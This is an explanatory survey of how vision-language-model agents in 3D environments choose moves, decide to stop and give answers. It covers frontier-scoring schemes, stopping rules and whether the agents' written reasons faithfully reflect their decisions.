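# Explaining why language-model agents move, stop and answer when they explore 3D environments

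## How an exploring agent works and what explaining it means

An exploring agent is a robot, or a simulated camera standing in for one, that moves through an unfamiliar building to carry out a request in ordinary language. Most current designs rely on a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text. During one run, or episode, the agent must repeatedly decide where to go next and whether to stop, and at the end it must give an answer or declare that it has arrived. Someone whose robot went down the hall, stopped at the kitchen door and reported that the stove was off might ask why it did any of these things. That "why" covers several questions, and the agent's design largely determines which of them anyone can answer.

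### The three tasks

The stove robot is doing embodied question answering (EQA), in which an agent must move through a 3D scene to find the answer to a question about it. *Explore until Confident* (Ren, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses the same case, in which the robot starts at a random location, explores, and stops when it is confident of its answer. The paper's questions are multiple choice, such as which of four rooms the owner left a black suitcase in. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists EQA next to visual question answering, an older task where the agent answers questions about visual content. There, someone else has usually chosen the picture, but an EQA agent has to find the relevant view itself, so a wrong answer may come from looking in the wrong place as well as from misreading what was there.

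In object-goal navigation, an agent is given only the name of a type of object. *StopWatch* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that has to fetch a towel in a home it has never seen. The robot must find a towel and stop near it within a limited number of steps. It gives no verbal answer, so stopping is how it signals that it has found one.

In vision-and-language navigation, or route following, the agent gets much more guidance. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example instruction "go towards the kitchen, and stop near the sink". The agent succeeds if it stops within a set distance of the right place, typically 3 metres. A particular clause of the instruction may explain a turn in this task, whereas a turn in the towel search can only rest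 on a guess about where people keep towels.

The three tasks are similar enough that one agent can attempt them all. *Uni-LaViRA* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats them and drone flight as a single problem, in which the agent takes a request in words, its current view, its position and a history, and outputs a movement. But the navigation tasks are scored on where the agent ends up, while EQA is usually scored on the answer, which an agent can get right from the wrong room.

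### One step of the loop

Suppose the stove robot works like the one Ren and colleagues designed. It pauses and takes a colour image and a depth image. Software uses the depth image to update a map of which space is free and which space the robot has already seen. The VLM then receives the colour image with several prompts, and its output probabilities provide a probability for each possible answer, a score for whether the current view is relevant enough to answer from, and values for the directions worth exploring.

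The agent then applies its stopping rule, the test or model output that ends exploration. Here the software keeps a set of answers that are still possible, and the robot stops when only one is left. Otherwise the planner, which chooses where the agent goes next, picks a frontier, a reachable place on the boundary between explored and unexplored space. The planner favours frontiers in directions that the VLM gave high values. The robot drives up to 3 metres, takes new images, and repeats the cycle until one answer remains or it runs out of steps.

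Other agents add steps between receiving an image and making a decision. *ObsGraph* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) stores images in a graph of rooms, views and objects. At each planning step, a language model retrieves the few entries relevant to the task, and a VLM judges whether they are sufficient. If they are not, the VLM chooses between exploring more of a room, getting a better view of something already seen, and heading for a frontier. An image that the language model does not retrieve cannot contribute to the VLM's judgement, even if the robot took it a minute earlier.

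What counts as a "move" also varies. In the simulator that Ding and colleagues use, ground robots go forward 0.25 metres or turn 30 degrees at a time. One VLM picks a direction, a second marks a target in the image, and a conventional controller works out the path, so neither VLM picks the individual motions. If the owner asks why the robot swerved beside the sofa, the answer may be that the map showed an obstacle there and no VLM was involved.

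### The loop as a policy

Li, Wang and Vasconcelos (2026), in *Learning to Think and Explore in 3D World*, give a compact notation for all this, which they use for an agent named Act3D. They treat exploration as a partially observable Markov decision process, meaning that the world has a definite state at each step and the agent sees only part of it. The state consists of a fixed scene and the camera's current pose *c*ₜ (position and viewing direction). The agent never receives the scene itself, only the image *o*ₜ from that pose. It writes a thought *z*ₜ and then takes an action *a*ₜ. With *q* for the question, the history at step *t* is

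*h*ₜ = (*q*, *o*₀, *z*₀, *a*₀, *c*₁, *o*₁, *z*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *c*ₜ, *o*ₜ, *z*ₜ)

and the agent's policy π draws the next action from a probability distribution that depends on that history:

*a*ₜ ~ π(· | *h*ₜ).

At each step, the agent either moves the camera or chooses STOP(*y*), which ends the episode and returns *y* as the answer. An episode that reaches the step limit without an answer counts as wrong. In route following, *q* is the instruction, and in object search it is the name of the object. Both tasks use STOP without *y*.

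These two lines show much of what makes explanation difficult. The ~ means that the action is sampled. Act3D's environment is deterministic, so any variation between two runs from the same start comes from the policy, and a full account of a left turn might have to mention that a right turn was nearly as likely. The thought *z*ₜ is only one item in the history, and the action may depend on it or directly on the images. Li and colleagues can define the agent's belief about the hidden scene as a probability distribution over scenes given *h*ₜ, but Act3D does not compute this distribution. Whatever it "believes" about the next room is implicit in the VLM's processing of the history, so an investigator has no explicit map to inspect.

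### Modular agents and single-model agents

A modular agent divides this policy among separate functions. Zhai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-Centric Embodied Question Answer*, write theirs as one conditional. Let *R* stand for whatever the retriever fetches from memory for question *q*, and let *s* be the agent's current state. Then, with words in place of their symbols:

- if Stop(*q*, *R*) = yes, the agent returns Answer(*q*, *s*, *R*);
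- if not, it goes to Plan(*s*, *o*, *q*, *R*), where *o* is the current observation.

Stop returns yes when the VLM's confidence that it can answer exceeds a threshold γ. (The agent also stops when it runs out of steps.) Someone investigating a premature halt therefore has only the question, the retrieved memories, the confidence and γ to inspect.

The modules in a modular agent often send different prompts to the same VLM rather than to separate models. Lee and colleagues ask one model both whether to stop and where to explore, in separate queries so that the two decisions do not interfere. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *CPNav*, use one query to detect the goal and another to score each candidate move. Their software records the position, the candidates and the scores at every step. The resulting episode log (the time-ordered record of one run) is unusually useful because it includes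 the moves that the agent did not make. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Structure over Reasoning*, limit the model's role further. Their agent asks a small VLM which direction looks like the goal and whether the view justifies stopping, but ordinary code makes the decision using the replies as evidence, so the agent may keep moving even after a "yes" to the second question.

In a single-model agent, the same network outputs moves, stops and answers. Liu and colleagues describe this as the dominant approach in navigation. Developers take a pretrained VLM and train it further on expert demonstrations. A VLM trained further to output a robot's movements is called a vision-language-action model (VLA). The single-model agent in *FutureNav* (2026), which follows routes, reads the instruction and the images so far and writes its next action as text, choosing among forward, left, right and STOP.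 *ESI-Bench* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives VLMs a similar interface for questions about a scene, and one of the available actions is to commit to an answer and state a confidence in it.

A design of this kind has no threshold to look up. The available evidence is the text, including any thought trace (what the agent writes about its situation before it acts), and, for those with sufficient access, the probabilities of the output words and the activity inside the network. Not every model provides this access. Ren and colleagues needed output probabilities for their stopping rule, so they could not use GPT-4V, which they regarded as the strongest VLM of the time.

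Many systems fall between the two designs. Liu and colleagues train one model to write down which objects are in view and how far away the goal is, and a second model to read that text and act. A person can check the text against the image, but the second model also receives the images, so the text is not its only source of information. Ding and colleagues have a general-purpose VLM issue tool calls, which are structured requests that software outside the model carries out. These include turning, backtracking to an earlier point and double-checking a possible stopping place. Each call has fields for the model's analysis of its progress and its reasoning.

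| Agent | Available for the move | Available for the stop | Available for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Map, frontiers, value of each direction | Relevance score, answers still possible | Probability of each option |
| Zhai and colleagues | Retrieved memories, choice among marked directions | Retrieved memories, confidence, threshold | Retrieved memories |
| Chen and colleagues | All candidate moves with scores | Output of the goal-detection query | None (object search) |
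| Ding and colleagues | Tool call, written reasoning, target in the image | Stop or double-check call, written reasoning | Answer text, written reasoning |
| Liu and colleagues | Text on objects in view and distance | The same text, probability of STOP | None (object search) |
| Li and colleagues (Act3D) | Thought, action | Thought, STOP | Thought, answer text |

The upper rows contain more numbers, but that doesn't necessarily make those agents more explainable than the ones in the lower rows. A VLM produced most of the numbers, and why it gave one doorway 0.78 and another 0.52 is as hard to explain as anything in Act3D.

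### Four questions in one "why"

Suppose the stove robot stops at the kitchen door, writes "the knobs all point up, so the stove is off", and answers "off". Why did it stop there and give that answer?

One reply cites the rule that fired, which is that the stove robot's confidence of 0.86 was above the threshold of 0.8. For some agents, this kind of reply explains almost everything. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes a rover whose operator asks "why did you go to Waypoint C instead of Waypoint B?" The rover's control program had turned a sensor reading into an explicit belief that an obstacle lay on the way to B, and had changed the plan because the rover must not hit obstacles. The trace of those events answers the operator's question. The stove robot's trace explains less, because it doesn't show how the robot arrived at 0.86.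 For a single-model agent, the corresponding reply is even less informative, since it reports only that the model output STOP.

The owner may instead want to know which input mattered. If the robot would have said "off" even with the stove hidden behind a cupboard door, the image of the stove made no difference, and the wording of the question may have led to the answer. Finding out what would have happened otherwise generally means changing something and running the agent again. The result also depends on the change, because blanking out the stove is a different test from replacing it with a lit one.

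A third question is whether the stated reason actually led to the answer. The robot cited the knobs. It may have used them, or it may have settled on "off" some other way and then produced the kind of explanation that usually accompanies that answer. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes and cites a fallen tree. If the tree was the reason, the car should stay in its lane when the tree is removed. Showing that an input mattered does not show that the stated reason did, because the stove's pixels may have affected the answer for some reason other than the position of the knobs.

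Finally, one can ask what in training produced the habit. Liu and colleagues point out that an expert demonstration contains a single STOP, at the end, and only for the object categories that served as goals in training. Their training data average roughly 80 images per demonstration, so they contain far more searching than stopping. Li and colleagues reward Act3D mainly for correct answers, but a correct episode that never brings the relevant object into view earns a bonus for each additional look, up to a cap. These facts bear on why an agent tends to walk past towels or take one more look, but they do not settle why it did so in a particular episode.

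### Plausible, faithful, grounded and calibrated

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the process that produced the decision. They call conflating the two dangerous, and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies the same distinction to the reasoning that VLMs write. If a robot writes "I went into the bathroom because towels are usually there", the explanation is plausible whatever the robot did internally, but it is faithful only if that expectation about towels actually caused the robot to go there.

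Foutter and colleagues make the idea of faithfulness more exact. Write *o* for the observation, *z* for the written reasoning and *a* for the action. Any agent that writes before it acts satisfies

π(*a*, *z* | *o*) = π(*a* | *z*, *o*) π(*z* | *o*).

The first factor still contains *o*, so the model can choose its action from the image and pay no attention to what it has just written. In their strict sense, a faithful agent reasons through a chain of stages *z*₁, …, *z*ₖ, each of which depends only on the one before:

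π(*a*, *z* | *o*) = p(*z*₁ | *o*) p(*z*₂ | *z*₁) ⋯ p(*z*ₖ | *z*ₖ₋₁) p(*a* | *z*ₖ).

Now the observation can influence the action only through the text. If someone overwrites the last stage, changing "take the left door" to "take the right door", the robot should go right. This standard is demanding, arguably too demanding for a robot that also needs the image to avoid the door frame, and in practice a thought may only partly determine the action. Foutter and colleagues also distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves the agent's performance. Writing notes might make a robot better at finding towels even if the notes do not reflect how it chooses a door.

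A statement or answer is grounded if the agent's observations support it. "The milk is on the counter" is grounded if one of the robot's images shows the milk there, and ungrounded if the robot only inferred it because the room is a kitchen. A grounded reason can still be unfaithful. For example, a robot may explain a left turn by correctly mentioning a fridge on its left, when it would have turned left anyway. Foutter and colleagues point out that a whole trace can likewise be consistent with the scene, with itself and with the action, even though the model computes the action another way.

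Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the model is right. When a calibrated robot reports 80 per cent confidence that a window is shut, the window is shut about four times in five. Hong and colleagues use the word slightly differently, to mean that confidence matches the quality of the evidence. If the stove is off in 95 per cent of homes, a robot could report "off" with 95 per cent confidence in every home without ever entering the kitchen. Its confidence would be perfectly calibrated by the first definition, but it would not match the quality of the robot's evidence.

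## How scores, maps and planners choose the next move

Modular agents differ in how much they rely on the VLM, rather than ordinary software, to choose a move. Later agents followed the design of Ren and colleagues' 2024 agent, which other papers call Explore-EQA.

### Semantic values and a weighted draw

After the Explore-EQA robot takes an image, its software picks three well-separated points of open floor and labels them A, B and C on the image. It then prompts the VLM twice. In the first prompt, it gives the owner's question and asks which lettered direction to explore. The software reads the probability of each letter, rather than accepting a single letter as the answer, and rescales the three probabilities to sum to one. Each point's rescaled probability is its local semantic value (LSV). In the second prompt, the software asks whether any direction in the image is worth exploring.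 The probability of "Yes" is the global semantic value (GSV), which all three points share. The planner needs both values because the LSVs always sum to one, so three corners of an irrelevant bathroom would get the same total as three doorways off a hall.

For a point *p*, the software combines the two values:

SV(*p*) = exp(τ₁ · LSV(*p*) + τ₂ · GSV(*p*)).

The constants τ₁ and τ₂ set how strongly the VLM's output counts. The software saves each semantic value on its map of the floor, blurred over the surrounding area, so an image can still influence a move several steps later. To rate a frontier, the software takes the value at that spot, SV(*p*), and the average value up to 3 metres beyond it in the unexplored direction, SV⁺(*p*). The frontier's weight is

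*w*(*p*) = exp(SV(*p*) + SV⁺(*p*)).

The planner then draws the next frontier at random, with each frontier's chance proportional to its weight.

Suppose that A, B and C have local values of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, that the global value is 0.9, and that both constants are 1. The semantic values are then 4.95, 3.00 and 2.72. If each point has a frontier and the averages beyond them are equal, the chances are about 80, 11 and 9 per cent. The robot will go somewhere other than A about one time in five. If it goes to B, a complete record of the scores shows only that B had an 11 per cent chance. An engineer who saved the random seed could replay the draw, but would learn only which random number came up.

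The odds are very sensitive to the constants. Ignoring the blurring, constants of 3 would turn the same VLM output into semantic values of about 122, 27 and 20, and A would be drawn almost every time. Ren and colleagues tried settings of 1, 3 and 5 on their 500 multiple-choice questions about scanned homes. Settings that were too high sped up exploration early in an episode but hurt it later, possibly because the robot stuck too closely to areas that the VLM had scored too highly. Without the global value, robots also started well but then got stuck in badly chosen places. With both values, the robot needed fewer steps than one that drew frontiers without semantic weights, and the gap became clear after 20 to 30 per cent of the allowed steps.

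So the scores carry useful information, but it is harder to establish what produces them. In one of the paper's examples, the robot is asked whether the grey curtain in the bedroom is down while it is looking at a living room, with a nightstand just visible through a door. The VLM favours the door, while CLIP, an older model that measures how well an image matches a text, responds mostly to the sofa. Ren and colleagues take this as evidence that the VLM can reason that the door may lead to the bedroom. That is plausible, but a general tendency to favour doors, whatever the question, could have produced the same probability.

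### Choosing a picture and giving a reason

*3D-Mem* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses pictures instead of the map of values. The software takes a picture facing each frontier and shows these pictures to the VLM, along with the question, the forward view and a few stored images of places already seen. The VLM either answers from a stored image or chooses a frontier by writing its number and then, on a new line, a reason. The example reason in the prompt is a door that may lead to the living room.

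The order matters if the reason is to serve as an explanation. A language model produces its output one token at a time, so the frontier number is already fixed when the first word of the reason appears. The reason may correctly describe what the VLM picked up on, but it cannot have contributed to the choice. *Autonomous Frontier-Based Exploration with VLM Guidance* (2026) uses the same order with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its prompt requires the number alone on the first line. (A model that reasons privately before it replies may have gone through similar considerations, but then the private text is what needs examining.) The 2026 system also keeps the whole run in one chat session, so the reason written after one move becomes part of the input for the next and can influence it.

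The agent in *GraphEQA* (Saxena, Buchanan and colleagues, 2024) builds a scene graph, a data structure that records rooms, objects and how they are connected. It adds the frontiers to this graph, and the software links each one to at most three objects within 2 metres. The VLM reads the graph as text, together with a few images, and chooses either an object to inspect or a frontier to visit. If it chooses a frontier, it must explain the choice by listing the linked objects, and the output format puts this explanation before the frontier's identifier. For example, a frontier beside a dining table might be a reasonable place to start counting dining chairs.

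This arrangement helps with explanation because the text can influence the choice and a reader can check the listed objects against the graph. But those objects may not have decided the move. When Saxena and colleagues removed the links between frontiers and objects, success fell from 63.5 to 59.5 per cent, the average number of planning steps stayed at 5.1, and the average path in successful episodes shortened from 12.6 to 11.1 metres. The links seem to help somewhat, but the agent achieves most of its success without them. The paper calls the agent's actions "explainable" after a qualitative look at them. That look is evidence that the explanations are plausible, but not that they are faithful.

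### Oscillation between frontiers

The 3D-Mem agent reconsiders its destination after every metre. This lets it abandon a bad choice early, but it can also walk back and forth between two frontiers without reaching either. The VLM's prompt doesn't include its previous choice of frontier, so when two pictures look about equally promising, a slightly different view may reverse the choice.

Yang and colleagues tried to stop the oscillation by making the agent reach each chosen frontier before it decided again. The oscillation stopped, but the agent did worse on 184 questions from OpenEQA, a benchmark of open-ended questions about scanned buildings. The answer score, which a language model assigns by comparing each answer with the correct one, fell from 52.6 to 50.5 out of 100. A version of the score that penalises long routes fell further, from 42.0 to 36.2, because the agent now had to walk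 all the way to a frontier even when it had chosen badly.

Explanations of single moves don't account well for oscillation. At one step the agent writes that the corridor may lead to the kitchen, and at the next that the tiled floor to the left suggests a kitchen. Each reason is sensible on its own, but neither explains why the robot spent six steps in the same three metres of hallway. It did so because nothing committed it to the same choice from one step to the next.

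### Prune-Then-Plan

*Prune-Then-Plan* (Frahm, Patel and colleagues, 2025) keeps most of 3D-Mem, but the VLM no longer makes the final choice of frontier. The method uses the VLM's scores only to rule out frontiers that look bad, and the agent goes to the nearest one left.

The software labels each frontier picture with a letter and reads the VLM's probability for each letter, much as Explore-EQA does. It then divides each probability by the highest one at that step. If *c*ᵢ is the probability for frontier *i*, its relative score is

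*s*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ / maxⱼ *c*ⱼ,

so the top frontier always scores 1 and a frontier with half its probability scores 0.5.

To interpret these scores, Frahm and colleagues ran the original agent on other OpenEQA questions and had two annotators label about 5,500 frontiers. The annotators marked a frontier as bad if it was clearly irrelevant to the question or unlikely to reveal anything new, and about 3,600 met that description. Let *N* be the number of bad frontiers in the calibration set and *F*(*s*) the fraction of them with a relative score of at most *s*. A new frontier gets the p-value

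*p* = (1 + *N*(1 − *F*(*s*))) / (1 + *N*).

The value *p* is roughly the share of known bad frontiers that scored higher than the new one. If *p* is 0.10, only about a tenth of them did, which is some evidence that the new frontier is worth visiting.

The cut follows the Holm–Bonferroni procedure, a standard way of testing several hypotheses at once. The software sorts the *K* frontiers from the lowest p-value to the highest and keeps the *j*th as long as it and all those before it satisfy

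*p*₍ⱼ₎ ≤ α / (*K* − *j* + 1).

Frahm and colleagues use α to control how many frontiers to keep. They chose 0.5 because it worked best on a separate set of questions. They don't claim that α limits the chance of a false rejection, as it would in statistics.

For example, four frontiers might have p-values of 0.02, 0.10, 0.55 and 0.80. The first passes because 0.02 is below its threshold of 0.5/4 = 0.125, and the second passes because 0.10 is below 0.5/3 ≈ 0.167. The third fails because 0.55 is above 0.5/2 = 0.25, so the software discards the third and fourth frontiers. If the shortest walkable path is 6 metres to the first frontier and 3 metres to the second, the agent heads for the second, although the VLM scored the first higher. It would do so even if a discarded frontier were only a metre away.

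The value of 0.02 is unrealistically high for a top-scored frontier. Its relative score is always 1, and no calibration score exceeds 1, so the formula gives it the lowest possible p-value, 1/(1 + *N*), which is well under 0.001 with a few thousand bad frontiers. The VLM's top-scored frontier therefore always survives, although the method can still choose a nearer one. The annotators could label top-scored frontiers as bad, but Frahm and colleagues left these out of the calibration set to avoid a pile-up of scores at 1.

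The calibration can therefore correct for habitual overconfidence, but not for an unusual burst of it. If the VLM habitually puts 98 per cent of its probability on one frontier, most bad frontiers in the calibration set will have relative scores close to zero, so the software may keep a rival that scores 0.02. If the VLM is unusually confident in the wrong frontier, the rivals score like typical bad frontiers, so the software discards them and the agent follows the VLM.

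Whether the software keeps a frontier also depends on the other frontiers. If three more frontiers with high p-values are added to the example, the second threshold falls to 0.5/6 ≈ 0.083. The software then discards the frontier at 0.10, and the agent goes to the first one instead, even though the second doorway and its score haven't changed. An explanation that described only the VLM's view of that doorway would miss the reason for the different move.

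Frahm and colleagues compared the agent with 3D-Mem on OpenEQA and on EXPRESS-Bench, a larger benchmark of the same kind, using the same open VLM for both agents. The answer scores here are lower than those Yang and colleagues report, partly because the agent's images must also support the answer.

| Measure | 3D-Mem, OpenEQA | Prune-Then-Plan, OpenEQA | 3D-Mem, EXPRESS-Bench | Prune-Then-Plan, EXPRESS-Bench |
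|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean turning angle between steps | 70.4° | 45.9° | 66.7° | 45.8° |
| Coverage of the scene over time | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Answer score | 29.2 | 34.3 | 37.8 | 39.5 |
| Answer score adjusted for route length | 24.7 | 29.1 | 25.6 | 25.7 |

The paths are clearly straighter, and the agent sees more of each building. The supplement to *Prune-Then-Plan* adds a direct measure of oscillation, the share of steps at which the agent faces the same set of frontiers as before. On EXPRESS-Bench, this share fell from 0.42 to 0.28. Much of the improvement could come from the distance rule alone. Walking towards the nearest frontier tends to keep it nearest, so the agent has less reason to turn back, regardless of how good the pruning is.

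The supplement also explains that efficiency barely improved on EXPRESS-Bench because about 80 per cent of the questions have answers within 10 metres of the start, where the two agents perform about equally well. For answers 10 to 20 metres away, the route-adjusted score rose from 46.5 to 52.6, counting only questions on which at least one agent scored above zero.

### How much the semantic choice contributes

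Frahm and colleagues also tested the VLM's scores and the distance to each frontier separately on EXPRESS-Bench. An agent that always followed the VLM's highest score got an answer score of 37.82. An agent that always went to the nearest frontier, regardless of the question, got 36.93. An agent that combined the two got 39.54.

The VLM's choices scored less than one point higher than the nearest-frontier rule. The evaluation covered 1,787 questions, and if scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of about 40 points, which is a guess, each average has a standard error of nearly one point. The VLM's advantage could therefore easily be noise, and even the combination's lead is not overwhelming. Results also vary by type of question. The VLM's choices scored 46.41 on whether something exists, compared with 39.61 for the nearest-frontier rule. The nearest-frontier rule did best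 of all three on the state of an object, such as whether a door is open.

The 3D-Mem paper reports a similar comparison, with a result more favourable to the VLM. When Yang and colleagues replaced the VLM's choice of frontier with the nearest one, the answer score on OpenEQA fell from 52.6 to 49.3, and the route-adjusted score fell from 42.0 to 31.0. They used GPT-4o, whereas Frahm and colleagues used a smaller open model. The questions also differ, since every OpenEQA answer lies at least 10 metres away, according to the *Prune-Then-Plan* supplement. Choosing well among frontiers probably matters more when the answer is further away, and probably affects the length of the route more than the final answer.

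These results should lower the weight given to semantic explanations of moves. Suppose a robot finds the stove and says it went left because kitchens are often at the back of a house. On a benchmark made up mostly of short searches, an agent with no idea where kitchens are would have done nearly as well. The robot's success is therefore weak evidence that its stated expectation helped, and even weaker evidence that the expectation caused the turn.

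However, the ablation does not show that semantic reasons are false, because comparing average answer scores can't establish what caused a move. In the agent that follows the VLM's top score, that score determines every move and may well reflect an expectation about kitchens. In Prune-Then-Plan, the robot went through the second doorway because the VLM scored it high enough to be kept after pruning, and because it was closer than the other remaining candidate. An expectation about kitchens explains at most the first of these reasons.

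### Pred-EQA and measures of back-and-forth movement

*Predict Before You Explore* tries to reduce the same instability by giving the VLM written context, rather than by using a distance rule as Prune-Then-Plan does. Its agent, Pred-EQA, keeps a to-do list for the search, which a high-level planner revises as new observations come in. The VLM that picks frontiers receives this list and a history of the trajectory, and is prompted to follow the plan or explain why the plan should change.

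The paper defines three measures of back-and-forth movement:

- The mean direction change is the average angle between one movement and the next.
- The frontier reselection rate is the share of steps at which the agent selects a frontier that it has selected before. With *f*ₜ as the frontier at step *t*, and *N* as the number of steps, it is (1/*N*) Σₜ **1**[*f*ₜ ∈ {*f*₁, …, *f*ₜ₋₁}], where **1**[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.
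- The position revisit rate is the share of steps at which the agent comes within a set distance of an earlier position.

With an 8-billion-parameter VLM, the baseline agent turned by 44.9° on average, while Pred-EQA turned by 28.1°. Frontier reselection fell from 12.8 to 4.6 per cent, and revisits within half a metre fell from 7.6 to 1.4 per cent. Adding only the planning reduced the average turn to 32.7°, and adding only the new memory reduced it to 37.9°, so both seem to contribute. Pred-EQA also raised the answer score on OpenEQA from 45.7 to 53.3.

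None of these measures shows that a particular reversal was a mistake. A robot that looks through a door, sees a bathroom and turns around has behaved sensibly but still adds a large angle to the average. The reselection rate also counts persistence as reselection. Pred-EQA moves at most a metre per step, so by the formula as printed, an agent that chooses the same distant frontier four times in a row counts as reselecting it three times. The measures are most informative when read alongside coverage and answer scores over many episodes.

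Pred-EQA's improvement also suggests that short-sighted selection was part of the problem. *A Deployable Embodied Vision-Language Navigation System with Hierarchical Cognition and Context-Aware Exploration* (2026) criticises most existing methods for picking whichever frontier looks best now without considering the order of visits. Such agents have no longer-term plan, so "it had the highest score" is a complete account of the selection rule. Pred-EQA has a written to-do list, but the VLM can depart from it, so a move that matches an item on the list may not have been caused by it.

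### What a full record of a move explains

If the log contains the scores, distances, thresholds and map, anyone can recompute a Prune-Then-Plan move exactly, or the odds of an Explore-EQA move. They can also answer some what-if questions with certainty. In the worked example, the agent would have gone to the first frontier if that frontier had been less than 3 metres away, or if the second frontier's p-value had been above 0.167. These answers assume the VLM's scores stay the same, so finding out what the robot would have done with the door shut still requires a new run.

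Designers can make more of a robot's choice of move exactly explainable by leaving more of it to rules. Zhang, Savaliya and colleagues (2026) argue in *FAST-EQA* that asking a VLM to pick a direction in the current image is inefficient and unintuitive when the robot is often in the wrong room. Their software looks for narrow gaps in the occupancy map, which are likely to be doors or hallways, and ranks each gap by the size of its cluster of map cells and by how close it is to unexplored space. These moves can be explained by geometry, without a VLM score. Language models still decide which rooms are relevant to the question and which room the robot is looking at, so those two decisions remain difficult to explain.

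In *Hierarchical Floorplan-Guided Vision-Language Exploration for Embodied Question Answering* (2026), the VLM instead chooses a target and one of three modes (explore a room, go to some objects, or find a room), and specialised planners handle the rest. Such an agent's log contains readable decisions like "find the kitchen". But the VLM that labels the rooms can only use room types that appear on the floorplan, so a "kitchen" in the log may be just the closest available label.

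A detailed prompt can make a score look more transparent than it is. *AnyGoal* (2026) asks its VLM to estimate the distance to each of up to four frontiers and the probability of finding the target there, then divide the probability by the distance. The VLM is allowed to output only a single letter, which the software converts into scores for the frontiers. The output doesn't show that the VLM computed any ratios, so it can't confirm that a frontier was chosen because it had the best ratio of probability to distance.

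Good performance also doesn't show what a score is based on. *OpenFrontier* (2026) uses a VLM to estimate how relevant each frontier is. When either of two much smaller open models replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash, success on a standard object-search benchmark dropped by less than 3 per cent. All three networks evidently produce scores good enough for the planner, but they may have reached those scores in different ways or even favoured different doorways.

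Only the score itself therefore remains unexplained. In the Explore-EQA example, a person could calculate every step from the local value of 0.7 to the 80 per cent chance by hand, but the planner's log contains no intermediate steps for the 0.7. An investigator can still test what affects the score, for instance by swapping the letters A and B on the image. If the high value stays with the letter A instead of following the doorway, the label was affecting the robot's route.

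## How the agent decides to stop exploring

An exploring agent can usually recover from a poor move in a few steps, but it can't correct a poor decision to stop, because stopping ends the episode. Designers have tried very different stopping rules, and the rule largely determines what an observer can conclude from a stop.

The reason an agent stops exploring depends on its design. MemoryEQA, which Zhai and colleagues built, stops when the VLM rates its own confidence highly enough. EfficientEQA, which Cheng, Li and colleagues describe in *Efficient EQA* (2024), stops when one image matches the question unusually well. Fine-EQA, the agent in *Beyond the Destination* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), stops when a VLM rates the current image as sufficient. Explore-EQA stops when it has ruled out every answer but one.

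| Agent | What ends the search | What an observer can say |
|---|---|---|
| MemoryEQA | VLM picks "Medium" or higher on a confidence scale | The VLM picked that level |
| EfficientEQA | Image-question similarity far above the episode's average | This view matched the question much better than earlier ones |
| Fine-EQA | VLM replies "yes" when asked if the image is sufficient | The VLM replied "yes" |
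| Explore-EQA | One answer left in the set | Which views ruled out which answers, and how often the rule keeps the right answer on average |

### Asking the model whether it has seen enough

Zhai and colleagues set their confidence threshold with a multiple-choice question. They ask the VLM to rate how confident it is in answering from its current perspective, from A ("Very low") to E ("Very high"), and the agent stops at C ("Medium") or above. If an owner is told that the robot was "confident enough", its confidence may therefore have been only medium. The rule also does not tie a C to any particular rate of correct answers.

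Zhai and colleagues also tested how retrieved memories affect stopping. They started with an agent whose modules received no memories, then supplied memories only to the stopping query. On the multiple-choice questions from the Explore-EQA paper, the average search shortened from 79 to 70 per cent of the step limit, while the success rate fell from 44.6 to 43.5 per cent. The memories evidently affected when the agent stopped, but they could hardly have improved its answers, because the answering module still didn't receive them.

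Fine-EQA's log contains even less. GPT-4o-mini receives the question, the current image and an instruction to reply only "yes" or "no" without attempting an answer, so the reply contains no claim about the stove that a person could check against the picture. A second prompt then requests the answer and includes an instruction to guess if the image doesn't contain enough information, so a "yes" followed by "the stove is off" doesn't show that the model had already seen the stove's state when it replied "yes".

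Models also differ in how much evidence leads them to stop. When Jiang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with two other VLMs, the answer score stayed between 39.9 and 40.6, but the score that penalises long routes ranged from 16.2 to 20.9. The replacement models also wrote the answers, so stopping may not account for the whole difference. In a separate check, another VLM rated its confidence in the images at which agents stopped. The average was 0.59 for Fine-EQA and 0.55 for an agent that wandered at random and used GPT-4o-mini to decide when to stop. By this measure, careful exploration gave the agent only slightly better evidence when it stopped.

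FAST-EQA, Zhang and colleagues' agent, also lets its VLM decide whether it can answer. But once the robot is inside a relevant room, the software asks the VLM the question only while the robot still faces a region on its list of relevant regions. The VLM receives stored images as well as the current one. When this agent stops, then, the software has classified what the robot is facing as a relevant room, and a person can check whether that is correct.

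### Stopping at an outlier

EfficientEQA doesn't ask the VLM about its confidence. A smaller model, BLIP-2, scores how well each image matches the question. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores so far in the episode, the software computes

*z* = (similarity − μ) / σ

for the new image, and the agent stops when *z* exceeds 3. It never stops before the tenth step, because a handful of early scores would give unreliable estimates.

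Readers can easily recompute the rule and inspect the image that triggered it. But a high score shows only that the image resembles the question. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, the agent is asked what is on the outdoor grill and would stop at step 15. A picture of a grill with its lid shut might score as high as one that shows the food. The threshold also depends on where the agent starts. If it starts beside the grill, its first scores may all be high, and a later view would need an even higher score to pass the threshold.

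Cheng and colleagues assume that the scores of ordinary views follow a normal distribution, which would give each such view a 0.13 per cent chance of passing the threshold if μ and σ were known. If the software estimates them from ten earlier views, the chance is about 0.9 per cent, even when the scores are perfectly normal. The chance that at least one ordinary view passes also grows with each further view.

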